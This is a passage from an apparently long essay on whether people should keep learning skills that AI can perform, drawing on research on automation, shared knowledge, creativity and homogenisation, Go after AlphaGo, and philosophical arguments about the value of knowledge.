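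Tools also stop working. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real thinking has to be available wherever a person goes, while tools can be lost. They answer that brains fail temporarily too, as in sleep or drunkenness, and that a tool is reliable enough if it is generally there when its owner needs it. This is a fair answer about what counts as part of a mind, but it is less reassuring to someone whose tool has failed when they needed it.

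Aviation shows which skills are likely to be missing when automation stops. Margondai and colleagues report that pilots who rely on automation mostly keep the manual skill of flying but lose cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. They would need these skills most if they had to fly without the automation.

Whether a skill is worth keeping for emergencies depends on how often they happen and how serious they are. Suppose a skill takes 20 hours of practice a year and saves its owner five hours each time her AI is unavailable. If that happens ten times a year, the practice saves 50 hours and is well worth it. If it happens once in five years, the practice saves an average of one hour a year, and most people would sensibly let the skill go.

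The case for keeping a skill is stronger when a single failure can be disastrous. An airline can't justify letting its pilots' skills lapse by pointing to five years of perfect automation. More reliable automation even makes the problem harder in one respect, because pilots get less practice and are less prepared when something goes wrong. This is a reason for pilots, surgeons and power station operators to keep training, but it does not show that everyone else needs to.

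To be reliable here, an AI must stay available and affordable as well as accurate. A company can raise its prices or withdraw a model, and a network can go down. Otto owned his notebook, so no company could withdraw it. Competing suppliers, or models that run on people's own computers, would reduce the risk without anyone having to keep the skill.

### Adding to shared knowledge

Learning a skill may help other people as well as the learner, as in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, where accurate AI advice can erode a community's general knowledge. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the MIT research centre that published the model, gives the example of an investor. She needs to know how stocks differ from bonds, as well as how much risk she can tolerate and when she will want the money. As she learns, she adds a little to what others know.

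When someone decides how hard to study, she doesn't count what her studying contributes to the community, because almost all of that benefit goes to others. If an AI tells her which investments suit her, she can reasonably study less without making worse investment choices, but the community loses her contribution.

Shared knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new diseases or financial products appear. In simplified notation, the amount of general knowledge in the next period is:

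next G = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (G + A) + D)

Here G measures how precise the community's general knowledge is, A is what people add by learning, and D is how much the world changes. If G = 1, A = 0.25 and D = 0.2, the next G is 1 ÷ (1 ÷ 1.25 + 0.2) = 1, so people learn just enough to keep up with the change. In the model, when G is 1, a person gets the general part of a decision right about 68% of the time.

Suppose AI advice halves what people would add at any given level of general knowledge, so that A starts at 0.125. G begins to fall. This further weakens people's reason to learn, because knowing your own situation is less useful if you don't understand the general principles. What happens next depends on how strongly people respond. The table shows G for two communities, one that responds mildly and one that responds sharply. If general knowledge becomes 10% less likely to be right, people in the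 first cut their effort by 10%, while people in the second cut it by about 41%.

| Periods after AI arrives | G with a mild response | G with a sharp response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Long run | 0.68 | 0 |

(The numbers are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes that people's own effort adds little to what they already know about their own situation.)

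After one period the two communities look the same. In the long run, the first gets the general part of its decisions right about 59% of the time instead of 68%. The second had a stable level of general knowledge before AI arrived, but halving the effort eventually eliminates all of it.

As AI becomes more accurate, people put even less effort into learning, so this reason to keep learning becomes stronger. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that past a certain point, more accurate personal advice can leave a society worse off. The drastic policy the Stone Center draws from this is a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to let shared knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. A milder remedy is to improve how people pool what they learn, which always helps in the model.

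Some evidence suggests that people have begun to share less. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT came out, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved into private chats and company documents, and that people may use the time they save to work on harder problems and so contribute more. The model's pessimistic prediction depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which nobody has measured.

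The model also assumes that everyone is identical and that generations do not overlap, as Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. In reality, older people teach younger ones. Some people also study a subject because they love it, whatever AI can tell them, and they would keep adding to general knowledge after others had stopped.

At the end of 2026, the weakest assumption seems to be that only people produce general knowledge. In the basic model, AI gives personal advice and discovers nothing. But AI agents found a proof about fluid flow, and a published proof is general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI generates some knowledge of its own. As long as that knowledge can't fully replace what people learn, their other conclusions hold, but general knowledge no longer falls to zero. As AI gets better at research, a society's general knowledge depends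 less on what its members learn themselves.

However, AI is better at discovering some things than others. It can prove theorems using only a computer, but a nurse notices that patients on one ward keep falling at night because she is there. If she stops wondering why, that information may never reach an AI. The model is most convincing for this kind of knowledge, which people pick up while doing something else. Even then, it gives the nurse herself little reason to keep wondering, because the benefit goes mostly to others, but it does give her hospital a reason to leave her time for it.

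### Staying influential

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who contribute nothing others need may also lose their say in how things are run. It claims that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they have needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even where they have no vote, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate.

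According to this argument, institutions lose less by ignoring people when AI does the work. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions will lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that can collect its revenue from automated industry has less need to keep its citizens content. People who lose influence in one area then find it harder to resist losing it in another. For instance, people with less economic power find it harder to influence politics, and so to get laws passed that would protect their economic position.

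One objection is that many people already have influence without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and could manage with much less tax, yet the country has remained a democracy. People keep their property and voting rights when they stop being useful. They might even have more influence if each had an AI that read every proposed law and argued on their behalf.

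These examples offer some reassurance, but the institutions in each still depend on human work. A Norwegian government that abolished elections would need police officers to enforce the decision, and they might refuse. Rights have rarely had to survive without that protection, so how well they would survive is a matter of judgement. Kulveit and colleagues may overestimate how much rights would weaken and still be right that they would weaken.

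More reliable AI makes this worry stronger, since institutions can replace people only with something that works. But it is a poor argument for keeping most skills, because a skill gives people bargaining power only as long as others depend on them to use it. Staying excellent at her job gives a translator no bargaining power if clients can get the same translation from AI for almost nothing.

It is a better argument for deciding early who will own the AI and which decisions the law will reserve for people. It also supports learning how institutions work. A citizen whose AI reads the laws for her still has to notice if it stops representing her interests, and she can't rely entirely on the AI to tell her.

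## Does creativity come from learning?

If new ideas come from what people have learned, people who give up a skill because AI has it may also lose a source of new ideas. Those who stop learning may stop having new ideas. Many people claim that creativity comes from learning, but they mean different things by it.

The claim that creativity comes from learning can mean that knowledge supplies the material for new ideas, as in Boden's example of the cartoonists who drew Ken Livingstone as a newt. It can also mean that the practice involved in learning, such as struggling with an essay, trains people to find ideas. Or it can mean that learning is already creative, because the learner makes something new to her. Researchers can test the first two claims, but the third depends mostly on what we count as creative.

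### Learning as a kind of creativity

The psychologist Jean Piaget liked to tell a story about a small boy counting pebbles in a garden. The boy put the pebbles in a row and counted ten from left to right, then ten from right to left. He arranged them in a circle and got ten again. He was delighted, and later became a mathematician. Piaget pointed out that the boy hadn't just seen in the pebbles that their number doesn't depend on their order, since they had no order until he gave them one. Piaget thought that understanding something was almost literally inventing it, and he called a book on education *To Understand Is to Invent*.

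Beghetto and Kaufman (2007) named this kind of creativity "mini-c" and defined it as the "novel and personally meaningful interpretation of experiences, actions, and events". It is broader than Boden's psychological creativity, because only the learner has to find the new idea valuable.

If mini-c counts as creativity, much of learning is creative. Memorising a phone number is an exception because it involves no interpretation. The Singapore students who tried to invent the standard deviation were doing much the same thing as the boy with his pebbles. But calling this creativity doesn't show that the students or the boy will ever produce something new to the world, since millions of children work out that the order of counting doesn't matter and very few of them become mathematicians.

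### Years of preparation

The best-known evidence that new work requires knowledge is how long people take to produce it. Simon and Chase wrote in 1973 that they knew of nobody, not even Bobby Fischer, who had become a chess grandmaster with less than about ten years of intense study. To find out what players learn in that time, they showed a master and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. His advantage came from knowing thousands of patterns rather than from a better memory in general.

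Chess skill isn't the same as creativity, so Hayes (1981) looked for a similar delay among composers. He studied 76 famous composers and counted a piece as a masterwork if at least five recordings of it were on sale. Of more than 500 masterworks, only three came before the tenth year of the composer's career, all in the eighth or ninth year. Even Mozart, who was composing as a small child, didn't write a masterwork by this measure until he was about 21. Hayes found a shorter delay, of about six years, among painters.

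Recordings measure fame as well as quality, and in ten years of study composers also grow up, meet patrons and find orchestras willing to play their work. Hayes looked only at people who succeeded, so we can't learn from his results how many others prepared for ten years and produced nothing of note. His results still make it hard to believe that great music often comes from people who know little about music. But the composers were gaining both knowledge and practice, so we can't tell which they needed.

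Weisberg (1999) argues more directly that knowledge is the foundation of creativity, against the view that too much of it holds people back. He supports this by tracing famous ideas to their origins. Watson and Crick looked for a helix in DNA and built physical models of it partly because Linus Pauling had recently used models to find a helix in proteins. Picasso's *Guernica* reuses figures from an etching he had made two years earlier. On Weisberg's account, these people thought much as everyone else does but had unusual knowledge to draw on.

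Almost any idea resembles something earlier, so people can easily find a source for it afterwards. Knowledge also can't fully explain creativity. Pauling knew more chemistry than Watson or Crick, but he published an incorrect, three-stranded structure for DNA.

### When knowledge gets in the way

Psychologists have shown that a familiar method can stop people from seeing a better one. They call this the Einstellung effect. In the classic experiment, published in 1942, Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. The same method solved several more problems. Luchins then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The old method still worked (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so did the shorter 23 − 3. About four-fifths of the people who had practised the long method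 used it again, while almost nobody who came to the problem fresh used it.

These people had learned one trick a few minutes earlier, so they weren't experts. In 2008, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested expert chess players on positions that contained a well-known way to win and a shorter, less familiar one. Many strong players found the familiar win and missed the shorter one, although they could find it when the familiar one wasn't available. The familiar win reduced the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations below them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) cites this experiment as evidence that even experts can overlook better options when a familiar one is available.

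But Bilalić and colleagues also found that the stronger the players were, the less the familiar solution kept them from finding a better one. So the experiment doesn't support the advice to know less. A player who has learned one way to win may stop looking for others, but a grandmaster already knows enough of them to question the obvious one.

Simonton found a similar pattern in historical records. He compared the fame of 301 eminent people born between 1450 and 1850 with how much formal education they had. Among creators, such as writers, scientists and artists, fame rose with education up to about the later years of an undergraduate degree, then fell. This may be because too much training makes people conventional, or because people already doing original work saw no reason to stay at university, which in those centuries often meant studying theology or the classics.

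Formal education is also a poor measure of learning. Michael Faraday left school at about thirteen and read science in the books he bound as an apprentice. He counts as uneducated in this kind of comparison, though he had learned a great deal. In a later study of 911 operas by 59 composers, Simonton found signs that writing opera after opera could lead to worse ones, and that composers benefited from working in other genres too. This suggests that knowing only one way of doing things may hold people back, rather than knowledge itself.

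On this evidence, knowledge is close to necessary for major creative work, but what people know matters as well as how much. A chatbot might help by giving people a wider range of material, or hinder by giving them one more familiar answer to get stuck on.

### Can people practise having ideas?

Writers often discover what they think by writing. Preiss and Sternberg (2025), in *Human Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, worry that people who delegate writing will lose this chance to explore their ideas. They quote the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who observed that a poem's metre and imagery soon begin to limit what the poet can write, and that the poet ends up serving the poem. Bruner called this "the freedom to be dominated by the object". People who ask AI for a finished poem miss this experience because they don't have to find lines that fit.

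This is a plausible account of how practice could make people more creative, but Preiss and Sternberg argue for it without testing it. The best human evidence comes from studies of creativity training. Scott, Leritz and Mumford (2004) combined 70 of them and found that training raised scores by about 0.68 standard deviations on average. But many of the tests resembled the training exercises, so this may show only that people get better at what they practise. That improvement would still matter for people who practise planning essays or composing tunes.

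*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when AI helps with the practice. In the first of two experiments, 460 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a pair of trousers, with two minutes for each. For the first three objects, some people saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven general strategies for thinking of ideas, and the rest worked alone. After playing the game Snake for a minute, everyone tried a new object without AI.

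Working alone, people who had seen the AI's ideas did about as well as those who had never had help. People who had seen its strategies came up with ideas that were less original and less varied than those of people without help. When the researchers pooled ideas from different people, the ideas of those who had received strategies still resembled one another more, although the strategies were no longer on the screen.

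In the second experiment, 640 participants solved puzzles with one right answer, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" ("book"). Some first practised with the AI's answers in front of them, some with lists of associated words meant to guide them, and some alone. On two final puzzles without AI, the group given word lists had an accuracy 10.6 percentage points lower than the group that had practised alone (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). The group that had seen answers did not differ detectably from the group that had practised alone.

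This looks like the reverse of what happened in the trial with Turkish students, where answers did harm and hints didn't. But the Turkish tutor gave hints that teachers had designed for each problem, while Kumar and colleagues gave everyone the same kind of text, whatever they had tried. That text took time to read, and the guided participants may have been tired by the end. There was also little to learn from three word puzzles, so people who saw the answers didn't miss much. The experiments suggest that guidance isn't automatically better than answers, but because everything happened within about ten minutes, they are weak evidence about how someone's creativity changes after a year of using AI.

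### Better stories that are more alike

Most experiments on AI and creativity measure what people produce while they have its help. In an influential early one, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write a story of about eight sentences. Some wrote alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Compared with stories by people who wrote alone, readers rated stories from the five-idea group about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might want to develop the story. Less creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained hardly anything. But stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another.

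So each story was better, but the collection was less varied. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that much of the disagreement about AI comes from confusing novelty with diversity. Novelty depends on how far a single work departs from what came before, while diversity depends on how much the works in a set differ from each other, so a tool can increase one and reduce the other.

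Youngblood and colleagues describe a brainstorming study by Meincke and colleagues in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea from people without AI was unique. Among ideas from people using ChatGPT, 94% shared a concept with someone else's, and nine people independently called their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another study that Youngblood and colleagues cite, the ideas that any one person produced with ChatGPT were about as varied as those produced with a different aid. The loss of variety showed up only when the researchers compared people, so users can't easily notice it.

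*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found the same pattern. It reports effects in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI alone, compared with people alone | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |
| Creativity of people with AI, compared with people alone | +0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
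| Diversity of ideas from people with AI, compared with people alone | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 |

The loss of diversity is much larger than the gain in creativity, but the estimate of that loss comes from only six results in four studies, including Doshi and Hauser's. The gain in creativity is only just statistically significant and went mainly to laypeople. Holzner and colleagues found no clear benefit for people with academic or business backgrounds. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, so most of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The finding that AI alone is about as creative as people is therefore out of date.

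In other settings, the essays or ideas have stayed varied. Contractor and Reyes allowed some Middlebury students to use AI, and these students' essays were no more alike than the control group's, perhaps because most of the students used AI to explain the topic.

### Where the variety comes from

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, investigated which part of story writing a person has to do for the stories to stay varied. They divided the work into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and passed each story from one contributor to the next. Some chains were all people, some were all AI, and in the rest a person did one job and AI did the others. The experiment involved 333 people and produced 427 story versions.

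Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones (5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale), but the all-human stories were far more diverse (0.53 against 0.19 on a measure of how much their meanings differed). In one example, two AI chains produced the same plot, about a researcher who sees a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. Of two human chains given the same prompt, one wrote about an AI becoming conscious and the other about scientists who feared that one would.

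When a person wrote the plan and AI did everything else, the stories scored 0.36 for diversity, and readers rated them about as creative as the all-AI stories. When a person wrote the first draft from an AI plan, diversity was 0.28, because later AI revisions smoothed out much of what the writer had added. Human reviewers had almost no effect on diversity (0.21). Human revisers raised it to 0.40, but their stories had the lowest average creativity rating of any mixed group.

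The human chains may have scored badly for creativity partly because each story was written by strangers who had about 15 minutes each. A single author who cared about the story would probably do better. The study also had only about two dozen chains of each kind, and it used GPT-4 Turbo, which was an old model by the time the study came out. But the result about planning is what one would expect if knowledge supplies the material for ideas, because people draw on different reading and experience, while copies of the same model draw on the same knowledge.

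If so, better models might not solve the problem, and using several models might help only a little. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that researchers have found an "Artificial Hivemind" effect, in which even different models produce similar work. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, are more optimistic. They compared students' ideas for new products with GPT-4's, measuring quality by customers' willingness to buy. The AI's ideas were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%, but they were slightly less novel and considerably less varied. However, newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, and variety rose almost to the human level when the researchers pooled several companies' models or told the AI to answer as different kinds of people. Generating 1,000 ideas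 instead of 100 also helped, although the AI still rarely produced some kinds of ideas that students had.

How much variety matters depends on what the ideas are for. Someone who writes a bedtime story for her son loses nothing if a thousand other parents are telling nearly the same one. Variety matters more to a company that needs one great product from many attempts. In a made-up example, twenty people each suggest a different idea, and each idea has a 5% chance of being a hit. The chance of at least one hit is 64%. If AI doubles each idea's chance to 10% but the twenty people come up with only five different ideas, the chance of at least one hit falls to 41%. With ten different ideas it would be 65%, about the same as without AI. AI makes ideas so easy to produce that the company could also ask for hundreds more, but this helps only if some of them are new.

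### Go players after AlphaGo

Researchers can study Go over a longer period than any laboratory experiment covers, because professionals have recorded their games for centuries and AI overtook them at a known time. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, who later retired. One might have expected other professionals to give up on new ideas or to copy the machine's.

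Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used a later program, KataGo, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's best move. They measured novelty by how early each game departed from every sequence in the earlier records. Almost every game does so by the twentieth move or so, but it happened earlier after superhuman programs appeared. The quality of play, which had improved little in 66 years, also rose sharply.

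A new move can be a bad one, so it is useful to combine the two measures. Before superhuman AI, these first new moves reduced players' chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.1 points. So players departed from known sequences of moves sooner and lost less by doing so, which is close to the usual definition of creativity as producing something both new and valuable.

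The players may just have memorised the machine's moves. To test this, Shin and colleagues looked only at the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found the same improvement. They also added 600,000 moves from games KataGo played against itself to the records, treating them as earlier than the players' own moves. If players had been copying such games, their moves should have stopped counting as new, but the results hardly changed. Some copying surely happened, since players could have studied other programs or games, but it doesn't seem to explain everything.

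The timing of Go players' improvement suggests that they had to learn from the programs, not just watch them win. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that professionals' moves improved only a little after they could see AlphaGo's games. They improved much more once open-source programs let players see how the AI evaluated a position. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, the extra time players had to study may also explain some of the improvement. But the result fits the evidence that people learn more from AI when they work through an explanation than when they receive an answer.

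It is less clear how lasting or varied the new ideas were. Youngblood and colleagues report a 2025 study by Beheim of four centuries of opening moves, in which AI's disruption looks modest and brief. The variety of openings had been falling since the early 1980s, long before superhuman programs, as small groups of players merged into a few large ones. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues found a more lasting change in the middle of the game. They measured how much the fate of each group of stones depended on the others, and found that modern professionals leave more of these connections unresolved. The change began after 2008, when weaker Go programs were improving, was fastest between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a new level. Perhaps players soon agreed on a new set of good openings but kept playing the rest of the game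 differently.

Go players could also have come to play differently from their predecessors but more like each other. Something similar seems to happen in chess. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that groups of online players who had received more AI feedback used a narrower range of openings (a correlation of −0.59). The feedback may not be the cause, because more serious players may both seek more feedback and prefer the same respected openings.

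Go is also an unusually favourable case. Professionals already had years of training when the programs arrived, they had to play without AI in tournaments, and the programs could reliably identify good moves. Novelists can't get such reliable feedback. The Go evidence therefore shows that AI can make people more creative if they already know a lot and still have to perform alone. It gives less reason to expect the same for beginners who never have to work without a chatbot.

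### What does creative AI show?

Chatbots can write highly rated stories without having gone to school, but they do learn in their own way, mostly from human work. *The Human Nature of Generative AIs and the Technological Nature of Humanity* (2023) argues that the "intelligence" of language models consists almost entirely of what millions of people created, averaged and remixed. On this view, a model's success supports the idea that creativity depends on learning, because the model draws on a very large store of old material to produce new work.

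Some creative programs, however, did not learn from people. AlphaGo began with records of human games, but Cerioli and colleagues note that its successors mastered Go by playing against themselves, knowing only the rules. Within days or weeks, they discovered moves that people had missed for centuries. These programs still learned, through millions of games, so they aren't evidence of creativity without learning. But they show that creative programs can learn without human examples, at least in a game where the rules decide who has won.

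People can also adopt what machines discover. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which three AI players joined the first of several generations of people working on a problem. The AI players used a strategy so counterintuitive that only about one person in 600 found it alone. Other people learned the strategy without having to think of it themselves, and they were still passing it on four generations later, after the AI players had gone.

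A new product can therefore come from something other than a person who has learned. This was less obvious before generative AI, when nearly every poem, theorem or design came from someone who had studied for years. Hayes's ten-year figure describes how human composers come to write great music, but his data don't suggest that this is the only way it can come about.

For now, people's own learning affects what they can do with AI. In one study that Youngblood and colleagues cite, students revised their designs after seeing suggestions from GPT-3.5, and those with more expertise made better revisions. In another, professional artists produced better work than laypeople with the same image tools. Laypeople gain most from AI in many experiments, but an expert can gain less and still end up with better work. These results come from particular tools, though, and the expert's lead could shrink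 as the tools improve.

### Why this is a risky reason to value learning

A school might defend its music lessons by pointing out that composers need years of training. If the aim is for the world to have new music, the lessons are valuable only as a means to that end. If AI can supply music that is just as new and good, the school's argument is much weaker, even though composers do need the training.

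The argument weakens gradually as models improve. Society has a reason to want many people with different knowledge as long as they provide variety that AI lacks, and the results on homogenisation strengthen that reason. But it also depends on what models can't yet do, and Terwiesch and colleagues have already recovered much of the missing variety by using better prompts and more models. It also gives any one student little reason to practise, since her contribution to the world's variety is tiny.

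AI is less able to replace the creativity in Piaget's story, because nobody else can do the boy's understanding for him. But better AI removes the easy answer to why his discovery matters, which was that a child who makes such discoveries may one day make ones that other people need. We then have to ask whether understanding something for himself is good for him even if nobody else ever benefits.

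## Is learning worth having for its own sake?

Suppose Piaget's boy never became a mathematician and never told anyone about his pebbles. If his discovery was still good for him, and not only because he enjoyed it, then it had final value. Even if better AI could supply whatever the discovery might have led to, it couldn't remove that value. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years that learning has this kind of value, and their oldest evidence is that people want to know things they have no use for.

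### Wanting to know

Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, written in the fourth century BC, opens with the claim that all people by nature desire to know. He points to the pleasure we take in our senses, above all in sight. People like looking at things even when they don't intend to act, and he thinks this is because sight shows us so many differences between things. He says that mathematics began in Egypt because the priests there had leisure, and that people turned to philosophy only once they had nearly everything they needed for life and comfort. He concludes that they wanted to escape ignorance, not to gain some further advantage.

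John Henry Newman made a similar argument in the 1850s, when he was founding a Catholic university in Dublin and expected critics to ask what use its teaching would be. In *Discourse 5. Knowledge its Own End*, he reasons that if people admire a pursuit and keep it up for centuries even though it leads to nothing further, its purpose must lie in the pursuit itself. People have pursued knowledge in this way, so knowledge can be its own end.

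Both arguments infer what is valuable from what people want or admire. That inference is open to doubt, because interest in astrology has also lasted for centuries without showing that astrology is worthwhile. A sceptic could say that curiosity evolved because it helped our ancestors find food, and that people admire useless learning because it shows that the learner can afford not to work. Newman makes the second explanation tempting by calling such learning "a gentleman's knowledge". But explaining where a desire came from doesn't show that its object is worthless, since evolution presumably also explains why parents love their children.

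The best evidence that knowledge is worth having for its own sake is probably that people want it for its own sake. The philosophers Aylsworth and Castro (2024), in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, recall that John Stuart Mill thought nobody could prove a claim about ultimate value. He thought the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, and he used this to defend pleasure as the ultimate good. Aristotle and Newman offer the same kind of evidence for knowledge, so anyone who accepts it for pleasure needs a reason to reject it for knowledge.

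Aristotle's history is less reliable. Herodotus had already written that Egyptian geometry arose from a practical need to remeasure fields after the Nile flooded. Still, if Aristotle was right that people start to pursue learning for its own sake once they have what they need, AI that meets more of their needs could give them more reason to learn, or at least more time.

### Learning and human nature

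In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle makes a more ambitious argument, in which "happiness" means living well rather than feeling cheerful:

1. Happiness consists in using the best part of ourselves well.
2. The best part of ourselves is reason.
3. Reason is at its best when it contemplates the truth.
4. So the happiest life is a life of contemplation.

He supports this by comparing contemplation with other good activities. A generous person needs money and a brave one needs power, but a philosopher needs little beyond the necessities of life. People also contemplate for no further purpose, whereas nobody makes war just to be at war. He argues that even the gods must spend their time contemplating, because it would be absurd to imagine them signing contracts or returning deposits.

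The weakest premise is that reason is the best part of us. Aristotle says that a human being is reason more than anything else, but a critic could say the same of our capacity for love. Bernard Williams objected that people are also unusual in making fire and killing things for fun, and nobody concludes that we should do these things as much as possible. Aristotle concedes that a purely contemplative life is "too high for man". People have bodies and neighbours, so they also need health, food and ordinary virtues such as justice.

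He also says that those who know can be expected to pass their time more pleasantly than those still inquiring. He was praising the contemplation of what one already knows, not the work of learning it. He might well have welcomed a machine that shortened that work.

Vallier, in *On the Noble Uses of AI*, draws on Aristotle to make this case. A researcher who once spent hours hunting for sources can spend them thinking about what the sources mean. Vallier would accept the loss of some skills in exchange, provided that people can still evaluate, choose and reason through hard cases. He compares two patients with the same diagnosis. One asks an AI which treatment to have and has it. The other reads the research that the AI finds and takes a list of questions to discuss with her doctor. She may become slower at reading dense medical papers, but she gets better at weighing a decision.

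Vallier admits that people may use AI passively. The falling exam scores in the Chinese county suggest that many students there did not spend the hours they saved on higher thinking. It is also hard to tell in advance which work is mere drudgery, since someone looking for one source often comes across an unexpected idea.

In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka defends a view related to Aristotle's. He argues that a good human life develops the properties essential to being human, including the ability to form complex beliefs and act on complex plans. Learning develops this ability, so it is good in itself, even for someone who neither enjoys it nor wants it. Hurka avoids Williams's examples because he looks for what is essential to people, not what is unusual about them, and people who stopped making fire would still be human.

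But human beings are also essentially made of matter, and developing that property has no merit, so Hurka counts only the essential properties that depend on our being alive. This restriction gives sensible results, though a critic may suspect he chose it for that reason. In his later work he lists knowledge among the best things in life without deriving its value from human nature, which may be safer.

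Avigail Ferdman applied Hurka's approach to AI in 2023, arguing that people flourish by using their capacities and flourish less if technology leaves those capacities unused. Aylsworth and Castro are sympathetic but find the idea too broad, since hardly anyone's life is worse for not knowing how to churn butter or change a typewriter ribbon. Ferdman has more important capacities in mind, such as creativity, and she leaves open whether ChatGPT gives people more or fewer chances to use them.

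### Experiences and results

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. His argument is roughly this:

1. If only experiences mattered, a life in the machine could lack nothing.
2. A life in the machine would lack something, which is why most of us wouldn't plug in.
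3. So something besides experience matters.

Someone in the tank of Robert Nozick's experience machine could feel the thrill of proving a theorem without having proved anything. If she is missing something, then understanding has value beyond the pleasure it gives. Nozick suggested that we want to do things and not merely feel that we are doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make.

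People may also refuse the machine because they distrust it or dislike change. In a study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that their lives so far had been an illusion produced by such a machine. When he told them nothing about their real lives, roughly half preferred to stay connected. So people are probably reluctant to plug in partly because they are attached to the lives they have. But that attachment can't explain why the other half were willing to give up everything they knew for an unknown reality.

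Even if Nozick's argument succeeds, it shows only that things other than experience matter, not that learning is one of them. It also has little bearing on delegation, because a student who gets a correct answer from a chatbot is not living in an illusion. She is closer to someone using Nozick's "result machine", a less famous example from the same passage, which produces in the real world whatever result you would have produced. The essay or proof it produces is real, but you didn't do the work. Nozick was disturbed by such machines' "living of our lives for us".

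Most people are glad to have a machine wash their clothes, however, so we don't need to produce every result ourselves. Nozick's example doesn't explain why writing an essay should be different from doing the laundry.

### If nobody enjoys it or wants it

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for its own sake. On their view, learning is good for someone only if she enjoys it or it brings enjoyment later. Since the practice that teaches people most can feel slow and frustrating, hedonists have a fairly strong case for delegating much of it to AI.

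Mill tried to give learning more value within hedonism. He argued that some pleasures are higher than others, and that people who have experienced both kinds are the right judges of which are higher. Vallier uses this test to argue that people freed from mechanical work will prefer higher activities. But many people who have enjoyed both philosophy and television choose television in the evening. And if Mill's judges prefer a difficult book even though it gives them less pleasure, they seem to value something other than pleasure.

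Desire theorists hold that what is good for someone is getting what she wants. Nozick's machine is not a counterexample to this view, because people want to write a novel, not just to believe they have written one, and the machine doesn't give them that. On this view, learning is good for those who want to learn. Wendy, the student who had a chatbot plan her paper, liked planning essays but wanted the grade more, so according to a simple desire theory, she may have chosen well.

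More careful desire theories count only what people would want if they were well informed. That makes learning harder to dismiss, because someone who has never understood anything difficult may not know what she would be giving up. She might have to try learning something difficult to find out whether she wants to. But if she tries it and still doesn't care, a desire theorist can't give her any further reason to value it.

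The disagreement would matter most if AI gradually made people lose interest in understanding things. Desire theorists would have to say that people who had stopped wanting to understand but were otherwise satisfied had lost nothing. Aristotle and Hurka would say that these people's lives had become worse without their noticing.

You can test your view by imagining two people who are equally happy and get the same amount of what they want. One understands how living things evolved and why the stars shine, while the other has no idea and has never wondered. If the first seems to have something good that the second lacks, you probably think understanding is worth having for its own sake. Many people do, but someone who thinks the two lives are equally good hasn't made any obvious mistake.

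### Facts that seem worthless

Some knowledge seems to have no value. Ernest Sosa imagined scooping up a handful of sand at the beach and counting the grains. The count would be a new truth, yet it is hard to believe that knowing it would improve anyone's life. John Rawls similarly imagined a man who devotes himself to counting blades of grass. Aylsworth and Castro add London's taxi drivers, who spend years memorising 25,000 streets for a hard test. Learning the streets took effort and used to be very useful, but it is far from obvious that knowing them is valuable for its own sake.

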